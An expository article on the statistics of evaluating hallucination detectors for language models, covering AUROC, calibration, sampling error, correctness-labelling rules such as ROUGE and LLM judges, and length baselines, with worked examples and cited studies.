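Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when errors are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for this claim in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), and found that many made it without a citation or cited papers that don't argue it. They also proved that the two metrics differ in how they weight ranking mistakes, not in whether errors are rare. If two answers with neighbouring scores are in the wrong order, correcting them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when their scores are high.

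The example has two such pairs: the right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.5, and the answers at 0.3 and 0.2. Swapping the answers in either pair raises AUROC to 0.79, but AUPRC rises to 0.81 after the first swap and only to 0.79 after the second. AUPRC is therefore a reasonable choice when people will check only the most suspicious answers, but a poor one when the worst outcome is an error that looks safe, no matter how rare errors are.

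### Scores as probabilities

Calibration error measures whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of error, which none of the statistics above do. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups with similar scores. It finds the gap between each group's average score and its share of wrong answers, then averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

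If we split the ten answers into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half, the high half has an average score of 0.70, and 60 percent of its answers are wrong. The low half has an average score of 0.23, and 20 percent are wrong. The gaps between average score and error rate are 0.10 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.065. But if we group the same scores into intervals of width 0.1, almost every answer is alone in its group, and the ECE is 0.385. ECE needs many answers per group, and ECE values from studies that group answers differently may not be comparable.

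A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. The earlier detector that gave 0.8 to every wrong answer and 0.7 to every right one would have an ECE of 0.50 on these ten answers, with one group for each score. A detector that gave every answer 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, because 40 percent of the answers are wrong, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

AUROC does not detect the first problem because it stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, as *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) proves. That paper considers AUROC inadequate for autonomous systems that act on the stated probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also argues that ranking alone is less useful in deployment. The objection is sound where software uses the number itself, for example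 to weigh the harm a mistake would do. It has less force where the software only needs a cut-off, because a tester with labelled answers can convert a well-ranked score into probabilities afterward, although no order-preserving conversion can repair a bad ranking.

#### Rank-calibration error

Calibration error applies only to scores between 0 and 1, which excludes semantic entropy and perplexity. For such scores, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed rank-calibration error (RCE), which tests a weaker condition, that accuracy falls steadily as the score rises.

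1. Sort the answers by score and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. For each group, find the share of the other groups that have a lower or equal average score.
3. Find the share of the other groups that are at least as accurate.
4. Take the difference between the two shares, ignoring its sign, and average it over the groups.

If the ten answers are split into five groups of two, the groups' accuracies are 100, 50, 50, 100 and 0 percent, from the lowest scores to the highest. The group with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 is the most obviously out of place. Three of the four other groups have lower scores, but only one is at least as accurate, so the difference for this group is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The RCE is the average difference over all five groups, which is 0.30. In theory, the RCE is 0 when accuracy declines perfectly steadily as the score rises, and 0.5 when the score is completely uninformative.

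RCE accepts graded labels and scores on any scale. It can also vary independently of calibration error. Huang and colleagues proved that for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. But RCE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With two groups of five, the accuracies are 80 and 40 percent, and the same scores have an RCE of 0. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has thoroughly analysed the statistical behaviour of their estimate.

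RCE also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy fell steadily from 61 percent in the safest group to 59 percent in the riskiest, the score would get a perfect RCE of 0 but be almost useless for spotting errors. RCE can therefore supplement AUROC but can't replace it.

### The base rate and the cost of mistakes

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it catches 80 percent of errors and falsely flags 20 percent of right answers. If 50 percent of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 of the 500 wrong answers and 100 of the 500 right ones, so 80 percent of its alarms are correct. If 5 percent are wrong, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 190 of the 950 right ones, so only 40 of its 230 alarms, about 17 percent, are correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it compares wrong answers with right ones regardless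 of how many there are of each.

In general, for a base rate b, a share c of errors caught and a share f of right answers falsely flagged:

precision = b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

The detector may still be worth having at the 5 percent base rate. The 770 answers it doesn't flag contain only 10 errors, so their error rate is 1.3 percent instead of 5 percent. But it also wrongly flags 190 right answers, which someone has to check or the user never sees.

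Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary use does. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well language models and other tools spot false references in scientific bibliographies. More than half the references in their main test set were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6 percent of the false references and 5.0 percent of the genuine ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was about 92 percent. If only 2 percent of references were false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for submitted papers, its precision would be about 16 percent, the highest of the independent tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91 percent of the false references but also flagged 70 percent of the genuine ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 of its flags would be correct at the 2 percent rate.

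Treating precision as a fixed property of a detector can lead to large errors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose precision averaged 0.955 on two collections where most items were positive, but was 0.183 on a third where about one in ten was positive. The formula above predicted 0.177 for the third collection.

Even when the base rate stays the same, AUROC is a poor guide to how many correct answers are lost when a detector is used to withhold wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that answers 25 percent of questions wrongly and has a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough answers to bring the error rate down to 5 percent also discarded 52 percent of the correct answers. The loss fell below 5 percent only when the AUROC reached 0.95. The exact figures depend on the simulated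 scores, but they show that a detector with an AUROC clearly above chance can still discard many correct answers.

An operator also has to choose a threshold, usually on a set of labelled answers, and the resulting error rate may not hold on new questions. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) suggests this could happen because the new questions differ from the labelled ones or because the method is sensitive to the choice of threshold. AUROC can't reveal either problem because it doesn't use a threshold.

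Finally, all the statistics so far count every error equally, whether it is a wrong drug dose or a wrong film date. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that if the harm from an error has no upper limit, ranking answers only by their chance of being correct can be arbitrarily worse than ranking them by expected benefit. It proposes a replacement, UtilityAUC, which uses the benefit or harm of showing each answer. This measures what an operator wants to know, but someone has to assign a number to the harm from each kind of error, and two operators may reasonably choose different numbers.

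### Sampling error

An AUROC measured on a few hundred answers is an estimate, and another set of questions would give a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary. For an AUROC of A, measured on W wrong and R right answers, a common approximation is:

standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (W − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (R − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (W × R)

An AUROC of 0.75 measured on 50 wrong and 50 right answers has a standard error of 0.049, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. With 500 of each, the standard error falls to 0.015. But if only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the standard error is 0.041, hardly better than with 100 answers, because the small number of wrong answers limits the precision of the estimate. A test set with a realistic share of wrong answers therefore has to be very large.

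For the ten-answer example, the standard error is 0.17 and the interval would run from 0.41 to 1.09. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the method clearly fails here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such intervals for small evaluations. They rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations follow a bell curve, and they often miss the true value more than 5 percent of the time when observations are few.

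Many researchers use the bootstrap instead, which needs no formula for the standard error:

1. From a test set of N answers, draw N at random, returning each one before drawing the next. Some answers will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the AUROC of this new set.
3. Repeat the procedure a thousand times or more.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5 percent and the highest 2.5 percent of the results. The rest span the 95 percent interval.

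If the test set has several answers per question, the tester should bootstrap by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. *LoRU* uses 2,000 question-level resamples. But the bootstrap can't make up for a lack of data. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), most of the bootstrap intervals tested contained the true value less often than they should have, even with about 50 observations.

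#### Comparing two detectors

Small published gaps between detectors may be due to chance. If two detectors score 0.75 and 0.78, each on its own set of 50 wrong and 50 right answers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07. The gap would have to be near 0.14 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Testing both detectors on the same answers makes the comparison more precise. A set that happens to contain easy cases raises both AUROCs, and most of this shared effect cancels out in the difference. If the two AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.03. A gap of 0.03 would still be inconclusive, but one of 0.06 would be fairly convincing. In a paired bootstrap, the tester computes both AUROCs on each resample and records the difference. If the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes 0, chance is an unlikely explanation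 for the gap. Agnimo and colleagues compare detectors this way. Checking whether the detectors' separate intervals overlap is less sensitive because it ignores the pairing.

DeLong's test serves the same purpose but uses a formula. *Pinocchio* (2026) used both methods on 1,953 examples. Its own detector had an interval of 0.847 to 0.879, and the best of the baselines tested on the full set had an interval of 0.624 to 0.673. A test is hardly needed for a gap that wide, but it matters for the gaps of one or two hundredths that often separate the leading methods in a table.

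If a study compares dozens of detectors on one small test set, the winner probably owes part of its lead to luck, even if each detector's confidence interval is correct on its own. Traub and colleagues adjusted their tests for the number of comparisons. Another safeguard is to pick the winner on one set of questions and measure its performance on another.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining results from many test settings in an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The rating shows which methods win consistently, but not whether they win by enough to matter to a user. Resampling the questions doesn't account for uncertainty about the correctness labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using a single language model to judge answers could by itself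 give the measured AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04.

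## Deciding which answers count as correct

Testing a hallucination score requires a correctness label for each of several thousand answers, and few researchers label them by hand. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found only six that relied on human labels. The most common choice was an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct (26 papers), followed by word overlap with a reference answer (19), exact or approximate string matching (14) and embedding similarity (11). Of the 61 papers with automatic labels, researchers compared those labels with human verdicts in 14. If the labels are wrong, AUROC measures how well a score predicts those labels, which may be quite different from how well it predicts the truth.

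### Word overlap

ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers originally developed for scoring summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. The usual score combines the two:

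F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as correct if its F1 reaches a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* used 0.3, and Santilli and colleagues list several well-known papers that used 0.5, including those that introduced semantic entropy and EigenScore.

If the reference for the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12C", the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" shares one of two words with it and has an F1 of 0.50. The correct answer "The target of Sotorasib is the mutant protein KRAS G12C" has ten words, two of which match, so its precision is 0.2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.33. A threshold of 0.3 accepts both answers. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the correct answer, and it accepts the wrong one if a score equal to the threshold passes.

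Correct answers are often marked wrong because they are longer than the reference. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, the F1 is 2/(n + 1). To pass, such an answer can have at most three words at a threshold of 0.5, five at 0.3, and 19 at 0.1. Janiak and colleagues describe a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a full sentence naming Jane Austen and the year 1813. The reply failed because the reference was just "1813". They found that this was the most frequent kind of ROUGE error. Synonyms cause errors less often. For example, "elevation" scores 0 when the reference is "relief", although either word correctly names something a topographic map shows.

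Using recall alone removes the dependence on length. With a threshold of 1, the rule accepts any answer that contains all the reference's words in the right order. But it would also accept "KRAS G12D or KRAS G12C", and Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several answers.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common rule accepts an answer if its embedding is close enough to the reference's. Another, BERTScore, pairs each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities.

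These rules can in principle treat "elevation" and "relief" as related, but a wrong answer is often related to the right one too. For example, G12C and G12D are mutations of the same protein, and their embeddings are probably very similar. Janiak and colleagues checked how well several automatic measures reproduced an LLM judge's verdicts when the models answered without examples in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, BERTScore separated the answers judged right from those judged wrong with an AUROC of 0.77, while ROUGE reached 0.88. For Mistral 7B, BERTScore reached 0.73 and ROUGE 0.83. BERTScore, which uses embedding similarity, therefore did worse than ROUGE on both models, even though it requires more computation.

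### LLM judges and human annotators

An LLM judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to be labelled. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) prompts the judge to check only whether the answer matches the reference, not to assess its correctness independently. This check is easier than answering the question, and the judge can match answers whose wording differs too much for ROUGE.

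The wording of the prompt still affects which answers count as correct. *DRIFT* (2026) used GPT-4o as a judge and told it to accept an answer only if it expressed the same meaning as the reference "without introducing incorrect, conflicting, or extra information". Santilli and colleagues told their human annotators to accept extra information as long as it didn't contradict the reference. For the fado question, "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon" would be wrong under the first instruction and right under the second. The first instruction also brings back a link between length and correctness, because longer answers are more likely to contain extra information.

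Researchers check the other rules against human annotation, but human annotation often measures the same thing as a judge. Santilli and colleagues told annotators to ignore their own knowledge, do no research and decide only whether the answer was equivalent to the reference. If the reference is wrong, careful annotators will produce wrong labels.

Annotators also disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The three annotators in Janiak and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.80. Ilia and Aziz had two people label one model's answers and found a kappa of 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on questions chosen for their ambiguity. Because two people can judge the same answer differently, no detector can be expected to predict their labels perfectly.

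### Long answers

For long answers such as biographies, researchers commonly split the text into claims and label each one by checking it against retrieved passages, as FActScore does. They can then test a detector claim by claim, or combine the claim labels into one label for the whole answer.

Agnimo and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32. For AUROC, they counted an answer as an error if its F1 was below 0.5. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62, so it counts as correct. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40 and it counts as an error. Any answer with fewer than 11 supported claims counts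 as an error, even if everything in it is true. This is a reasonable measure of how informative and accurate an answer is, but a detector that predicts it well is partly predicting how much the model wrote.

The judge can also read claims too literally. *Beyond Questions* (2026) checked whether models' claims about a subject covered the facts in a reference set. One model described Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length. The judge did not accept this as covering the reference fact that it is a branch line, because none of the claims included that explicitly. Whether that is an error depends on what the test is for. Counting the missing fact as a hallucination would be misleading, because nothing in the model's description was false.

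### Refusals and requests for clarification

Studies differ in how they treat a model's refusal to answer. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. Agnimo and colleagues left them out of their short-answer test but counted them as correct in another test, which asked about things that don't exist.

Whether refusals are counted as wrong answers or excluded can affect a large part of the data. Janiak and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 4,150 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, without giving it the passages. It refused 924 questions when the prompt included five worked examples and 447 when it had none. With the examples, its accuracy was 18.3 percent counting refusals as wrong, and would have been about 23.5 percent excluding them. Mistral 7B, without examples, refused only two of the 3,842 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia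 questions.

Counting refusals as wrong can raise or lower AUROC, depending on the scores they receive. If we add two refusals to the ten-answer example, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.83 if the detector gives them the two highest scores, and falls to 0.50 if it gives them the two lowest. Sequence probability tends to give a refusal a high score because a refusal is usually a whole sentence. But if the model refuses every time it is sampled, semantic entropy will be near zero because the refusals all have much the same meaning.

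It seems better to leave refusals out when testing whether a score predicts factual errors. A refusal makes no factual claim, and a user can recognize one without a detector. Counting refusals as failures makes more sense in a test of how useful a model is.

Automatic rules don't always identify refusals. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Gemma models tended to abstain. These models scored low on an embedding measure but higher with a GPT-4 judge and a classifier trained on dialogue, so the measures led to opposite conclusions about how much the models hallucinated.

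Requests for clarification cause a similar problem. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), approximate string matching labelled these requests as wrong, for example when a reply asked which of several people with the same name the user meant. Such requests made up 4.0 percent of one small model's replies on PopQA, a collection of factual questions, but no more than 0.4 percent on TriviaQA. The probes were trained on TriviaQA, so their training data contained few requests for clarification labelled as wrong.

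### Label errors unrelated to the score

Some label errors have nothing to do with the hallucination score. Suppose that 10 percent of the answers labelled right are actually wrong, that 20 percent of those labelled wrong are actually right, and that the score's true AUROC is 0.80. The tester compares answers labelled wrong with answers labelled right, and these pairs are of four kinds:

| Labelled wrong, actually | Labelled right, actually | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher | Product |
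|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.576 |
| right | right | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| right | wrong | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The products add up to 0.71, which is the AUROC the tester will measure on average. Santilli and colleagues derive this four-part sum. It simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − r − w)

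where r is the share of mislabelled answers among those labelled right, and w is the share among those labelled wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the case where the two shares are equal.

Errors of this kind make every detector look worse because they multiply its margin over chance by the same factor, here 0.7. They don't change the order of the detectors on average, as long as r and w add up to less than 1, but they make the order harder to establish. A true gap of 0.02 between two detectors becomes 0.014, while the sampling error stays about the same.

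The formula also shows why labelling is difficult when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a labelling rule correctly labels all 50 as wrong but also labels 5 percent of the 950 right answers as wrong. The rule is 95 percent accurate, but about 48 of the roughly 98 answers it labels as wrong are actually right. This makes w 0.49, so a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65.

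### Label errors that share a cause with the score

Label errors can also raise AUROC. In the ten-answer example, suppose the two right answers with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 are long sentences. The detector gives them high scores because it uses sequence probability, and ROUGE labels them wrong because they have many more words than the reference. Six answers are now labelled wrong and four right. Of the 24 pairs, 22 are in the correct order, so AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.92, although neither the answers nor the scores have changed.

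If the rule had instead mislabelled the right answers scored 0.15 and 0.1, AUROC would have fallen to 0.42. The rule makes two mistakes in ten in both cases, so we can't tell from a labelling rule's error rate how much it distorts the result, or in which direction. The ranking of detectors can change too, because a detector whose scores don't depend on length would gain no systematic advantage from the mislabelled long sentences.

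Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another possible shared cause, besides length. A correct answer that uses unusual words may have low token probabilities, and so a high hallucination score, and it is also less likely to share words with the reference.

### The same detectors under different rules

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They applied seven labelling rules to the same answers, from four models on four question collections, and measured the AUROC of eight methods under each rule. They asked the models for a brief but complete sentence, which is hard to judge by its overlap with a short reference. The ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Simple measures of answer length were competitive under many of the overlap and embedding rules but came last when a language model labelled the answers.

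The rules were checked against human verdicts on 450 answers from one of the models, with four annotators for each answer. A prompted judge, Qwen2.5 72B, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another, matched the annotators' verdicts best. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 was next. These three rules also produced more consistent rankings of the detectors. Most of the overlap and embedding rules from earlier papers matched human verdicts poorly, often because of the threshold. The best threshold varied between collections and depended on how wordy the answers were, and some thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label.

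Janiak and colleagues made a similar comparison between ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and GPT-4o-mini as judge. Their human study covered 200 of Mistral's answers to questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries. The annotators agreed with 73.6 percent of the judge's "wrong" labels but only 40.1 percent of ROUGE-L's. Both methods flagged 95.7 percent of the answers that the annotators considered wrong.

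But the researchers deliberately weighted the sample toward answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The study is therefore good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two conflict, but poor evidence of how often either errs on ordinary answers. Mistral's accuracy on all the NQ-Open questions, with no examples in its prompt, better indicates how much the conflict matters. It is 39.0 percent according to the judge and 7.8 percent according to ROUGE, so ROUGE must have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted.

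The table compares the AUROC of three detectors and of answer length alone on NQ-Open under the two rules, again without examples in the prompt.

| Score | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

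For Mistral, semantic entropy has the lowest AUROC of the four under ROUGE and the highest under the judge. Perplexity's AUROC falls from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge, which is the source of the paper's headline claim that performance dropped by up to 45.9 percent. That figure is the difference, 0.268, divided by the new value. Divided by the starting value, the drop is 31 percent. Neither percentage accounts for chance being 0.5. Perplexity's lead over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

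This was the most extreme case. Averaged over three collections, Llama's results for perplexity and semantic entropy were slightly higher under the judge than under ROUGE. With five short question-and-answer examples in the prompt, the models' answers looked more like the references, and most of the gaps narrowed. ROUGE is therefore most misleading when a model answers in sentences and the references are a word or two long.

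If rankings depend on the labelling rule, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing the rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that perplexity was among the three best methods in 12.5 percent of their question-answering tests when they averaged results over several judges, and in 44 percent when they picked the labelling rule most favourable to it. For a score based on the least probable token, the share rose from 12.5 to 50 percent. A researcher can inflate a method's ranking unintentionally by trying several rules and keeping the one that gives sensible-looking results.

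### Automatic rules against human verdicts

Kulkarni and colleagues examined a wider range of automatic measures, including word overlap, embedding similarity, classifiers and GPT-4 as judge. The study covers 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, but it compares the measures with human labels on existing answers from two older benchmarks, Begin and HaluEval, not on the 37 models' output. It mostly concerns faithfulness to a supplied text.

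GPT-4 was the most consistent. Its agreement with the human labels averaged 0.74 over five sets of answers and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. These are weighted F1 scores, for which chance is between 0.50 and 0.56. An embedding measure got 0.83 on one set and 0.43 on another, on a scale where chance is 0.50. Two of the measures labelled every answer a hallucination in sets where most answers were hallucinations. They therefore agreed with more accurate measures most of the time, which is the "mirage" in the paper's subtitle. A labelling rule needs checking on answers like those in the actual test, including enough correct ones.

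Ilia and Aziz tested how the choice of correctness labels affects the ranking of detectors. They had people label the answers of four small open models to 100 trivia questions and 200 other factual questions, half of them ambiguous. They then computed the AUROC of seven hallucination scores, first with the human labels and then with labels from many automatic rules. They grouped the rules into good, medium and bad by their F1 against the human labels.

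Label errors lowered the AUROC of the best scores the most. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the best score was stated confidence, at 0.92. Good rules lowered this by 0.11 on average, and medium rules by 0.22. Some loss is expected even if the errors are unrelated to the score, because a score far above chance has more room to fall. But unrelated errors can't explain the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Under human labels, an entropy measure that ignores meaning was the worst of the seven scores, with an AUROC of 0.67. Bad rules raised it to 0.96 on average and usually moved it to first or second place, while the best score under human labels fell to sixth or seventh. This may be because the labels and the entropy measure both depend on answer length, since strict matching rejects long answers and this kind of entropy uses sequence probabilities.

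Even rules with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 produced noticeably different rankings. But each test had only 100 labelled answers, so the human-based ranking is uncertain too, with a standard error of around 0.05 for each AUROC. A score that came first partly by luck will tend to drop when the labels change. Ilia and Aziz resampled the questions and found similar patterns, so luck is unlikely to fully explain the differences.

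Their results also complicate the advice to replace ROUGE with an LLM judge. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the three rules that best matched the human labels were two language models and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L was mediocre. They recommend labelling a small sample by hand and comparing the AUROC from those labels with the AUROC from the automatic rule. Checking only how often the rule agrees with people would miss errors that are related to the hallucination scores.

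### How far an LLM judge can be trusted

A judge's own knowledge can interfere with comparing an answer to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference was changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge rejected an answer that matched the new reference because the true answer is Shere Khan. Replacing references at random reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy at following the reference from 98.3 to 71.1 percent on NQ-Open, and from 97.8 to 56.7 percent on a collection of science questions.

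A judge that can overrule the reference answer will sometimes be right about the facts when the reference is wrong, as a test of factuality requires. But the label then depends on what the judge has learned. If the judge and the model under study have learned the same misconception, the judge may accept a false answer even when the reference is correct. The model will often be confident about that answer too, so the detector gives it a low hallucination score, and the test counts the missed error as a success.

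*ECUASₙ* (2026) reports outdated answers, ambiguous questions and nonsensical references in TriviaQA. For example, the answer to a question about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final changes over time. The researchers removed such questions, leaving 455, and labelled some of the responses by hand. An outdated reference does more harm than a random label error because a model with newer training data may confidently give the current answer, which the test will record as a wrong answer with a low hallucination score.

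If the same model judges its own answers and computes P(True), one error can affect both the labels and the score. Santilli and colleagues expect this could inflate a detector's results, although they think the low error rate of judges limits the effect, and they did not measure it. The same concern applies to probes, which may learn to reproduce the mistakes of the judge that labelled their training data. To avoid this, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* used a Qwen model to label the training answers and a Llama model to label the test answers. Using different models reduces the risk, but they can still make the same mistakes.

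Judges do well when the task leaves them little room for interpretation. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) required every model to put one final decision in a box and allowed the judge to reply only yes or no. The researchers inspected 100 outputs and found that the judge disagreed with a person on one, an answer that contained a longer paraphrase. When the answer is a program, running tests removes the need for a judge.

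An answer's correctness label may differ between judging models or prompts, and even between two runs of the same judge with the same prompt. The AUROC measured with a single judge can therefore vary by as much as the gap between two competing detectors.

Using several judges reduces random error. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately for each judge and prompt, then averaging the results. Four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten helped little further. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for short answers.

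A tester can also try to correct for a judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a model's measured accuracy by using a sample of human-labeled answers to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 60 percent, the judge will report 0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 40, or 66 percent. Reversing the calculation, (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), recovers the true 60 percent. In this example, about 18 percent of the answers the judge accepts and 18 percent of those it rejects would be mislabeled, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.69. The earlier formula can recover the true AUROC, but only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the score.

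That condition can fail in comparisons, which is where a correction would be most useful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the case where a tester estimates a judge's error rates once and applies them to two models. If the judge errs at different rates on the two models, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong one with high apparent confidence, as happened in a case study with real data. Two detectors tested on the same answers share the same labels, but the label errors may be related to one detector's score but not the other's. Applying the same correction to both would then leave the bias in place, so the tester needs enough human labels to compute each detector's AUROC directly.

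## Simple baselines a detector has to beat

An AUROC above 0.5 shows only that a hallucination score does better than random numbers. Surface baselines, such as the number of words in the answer or the subject of the question, often do too, and they are easy to measure. If a detector reaches 0.73 on a test set where a word count reaches 0.69, its useful lead is only 0.04, even though it beats random numbers by 0.23.

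Buyers need to compare a detector with simple baselines such as word count because many detectors have to generate ten extra answers to each question, while counting words requires no extra answers. Researchers need the comparison to tell whether a model's probabilities or hidden states carry any information about the model's own errors.

### Answer length

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* offers two explanations: a model that has started on a wrong answer may add context to keep the text coherent, and one early mistake may lead to others. Janiak and colleagues compared several detectors with three measures of length, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC over their three question collections.

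| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the lengths of sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For each model, the best length measure scores within about 0.02 of semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues conclude that simple length measures can rival elaborate detectors even when the correctness labels come from an LLM judge.

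Santilli and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared labelling rules and found that the length of a single answer, in tokens or characters, ranked last when a language model assigned the labels.

Results from Agnimo and colleagues seem to support both sides. One of their test sets, RAGTruth, contains summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the response was the best predictor of an unsupported passage, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty score. But when the researchers divided the responses into five groups of similar length, the AUROC of token count within the groups averaged only 0.54 to 0.57.

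#### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "length". In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, the length-based scores closest to semantic entropy's, 0.751 and 0.713, both require several sampled answers. The spread of lengths is arguably a crude measure of disagreement between samples rather than a surface feature, because if a model answers a question with two words in one sample and twenty in the next, its answers probably differ in content too. The spread was also the best of the three length measures for Llama but the worst for Mistral, and choosing the best measure after seeing the results makes the baseline look stronger than it is.

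The length of one answer, which Santilli and colleagues measured, did less well. For Llama, it had the lowest AUROC of any score in the comparison, as it did in their study. The two studies' results still conflict for Mistral, where it beat perplexity and matched EigenScore.

Refusals may explain some of what is left, because Janiak and colleagues counted them as errors and they are usually longer than a correct answer in the format of the worked examples. On SQuAD, 924 of Llama's roughly 3,390 wrong answers were refusals, and the length of one answer had an AUROC of 0.687. If, at the extreme, every refusal was longer than every correct answer, length would have had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the remaining errors.

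Agnimo and colleagues excluded refusals from their short-answer test. Token count scored 0.59 to 0.64 across three models, while the best uncertainty score for each model reached 0.75 to 0.81. The questions and models were different, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that length modestly predicts factual errors in short answers once refusals are removed.

The prompt also affects how informative answer length is. Santilli and colleagues asked for full sentences, so the length of an answer depended partly on its phrasing. When the expected answer is a word or two, a long reply is more unusual and may mean the model is hedging or explaining itself.

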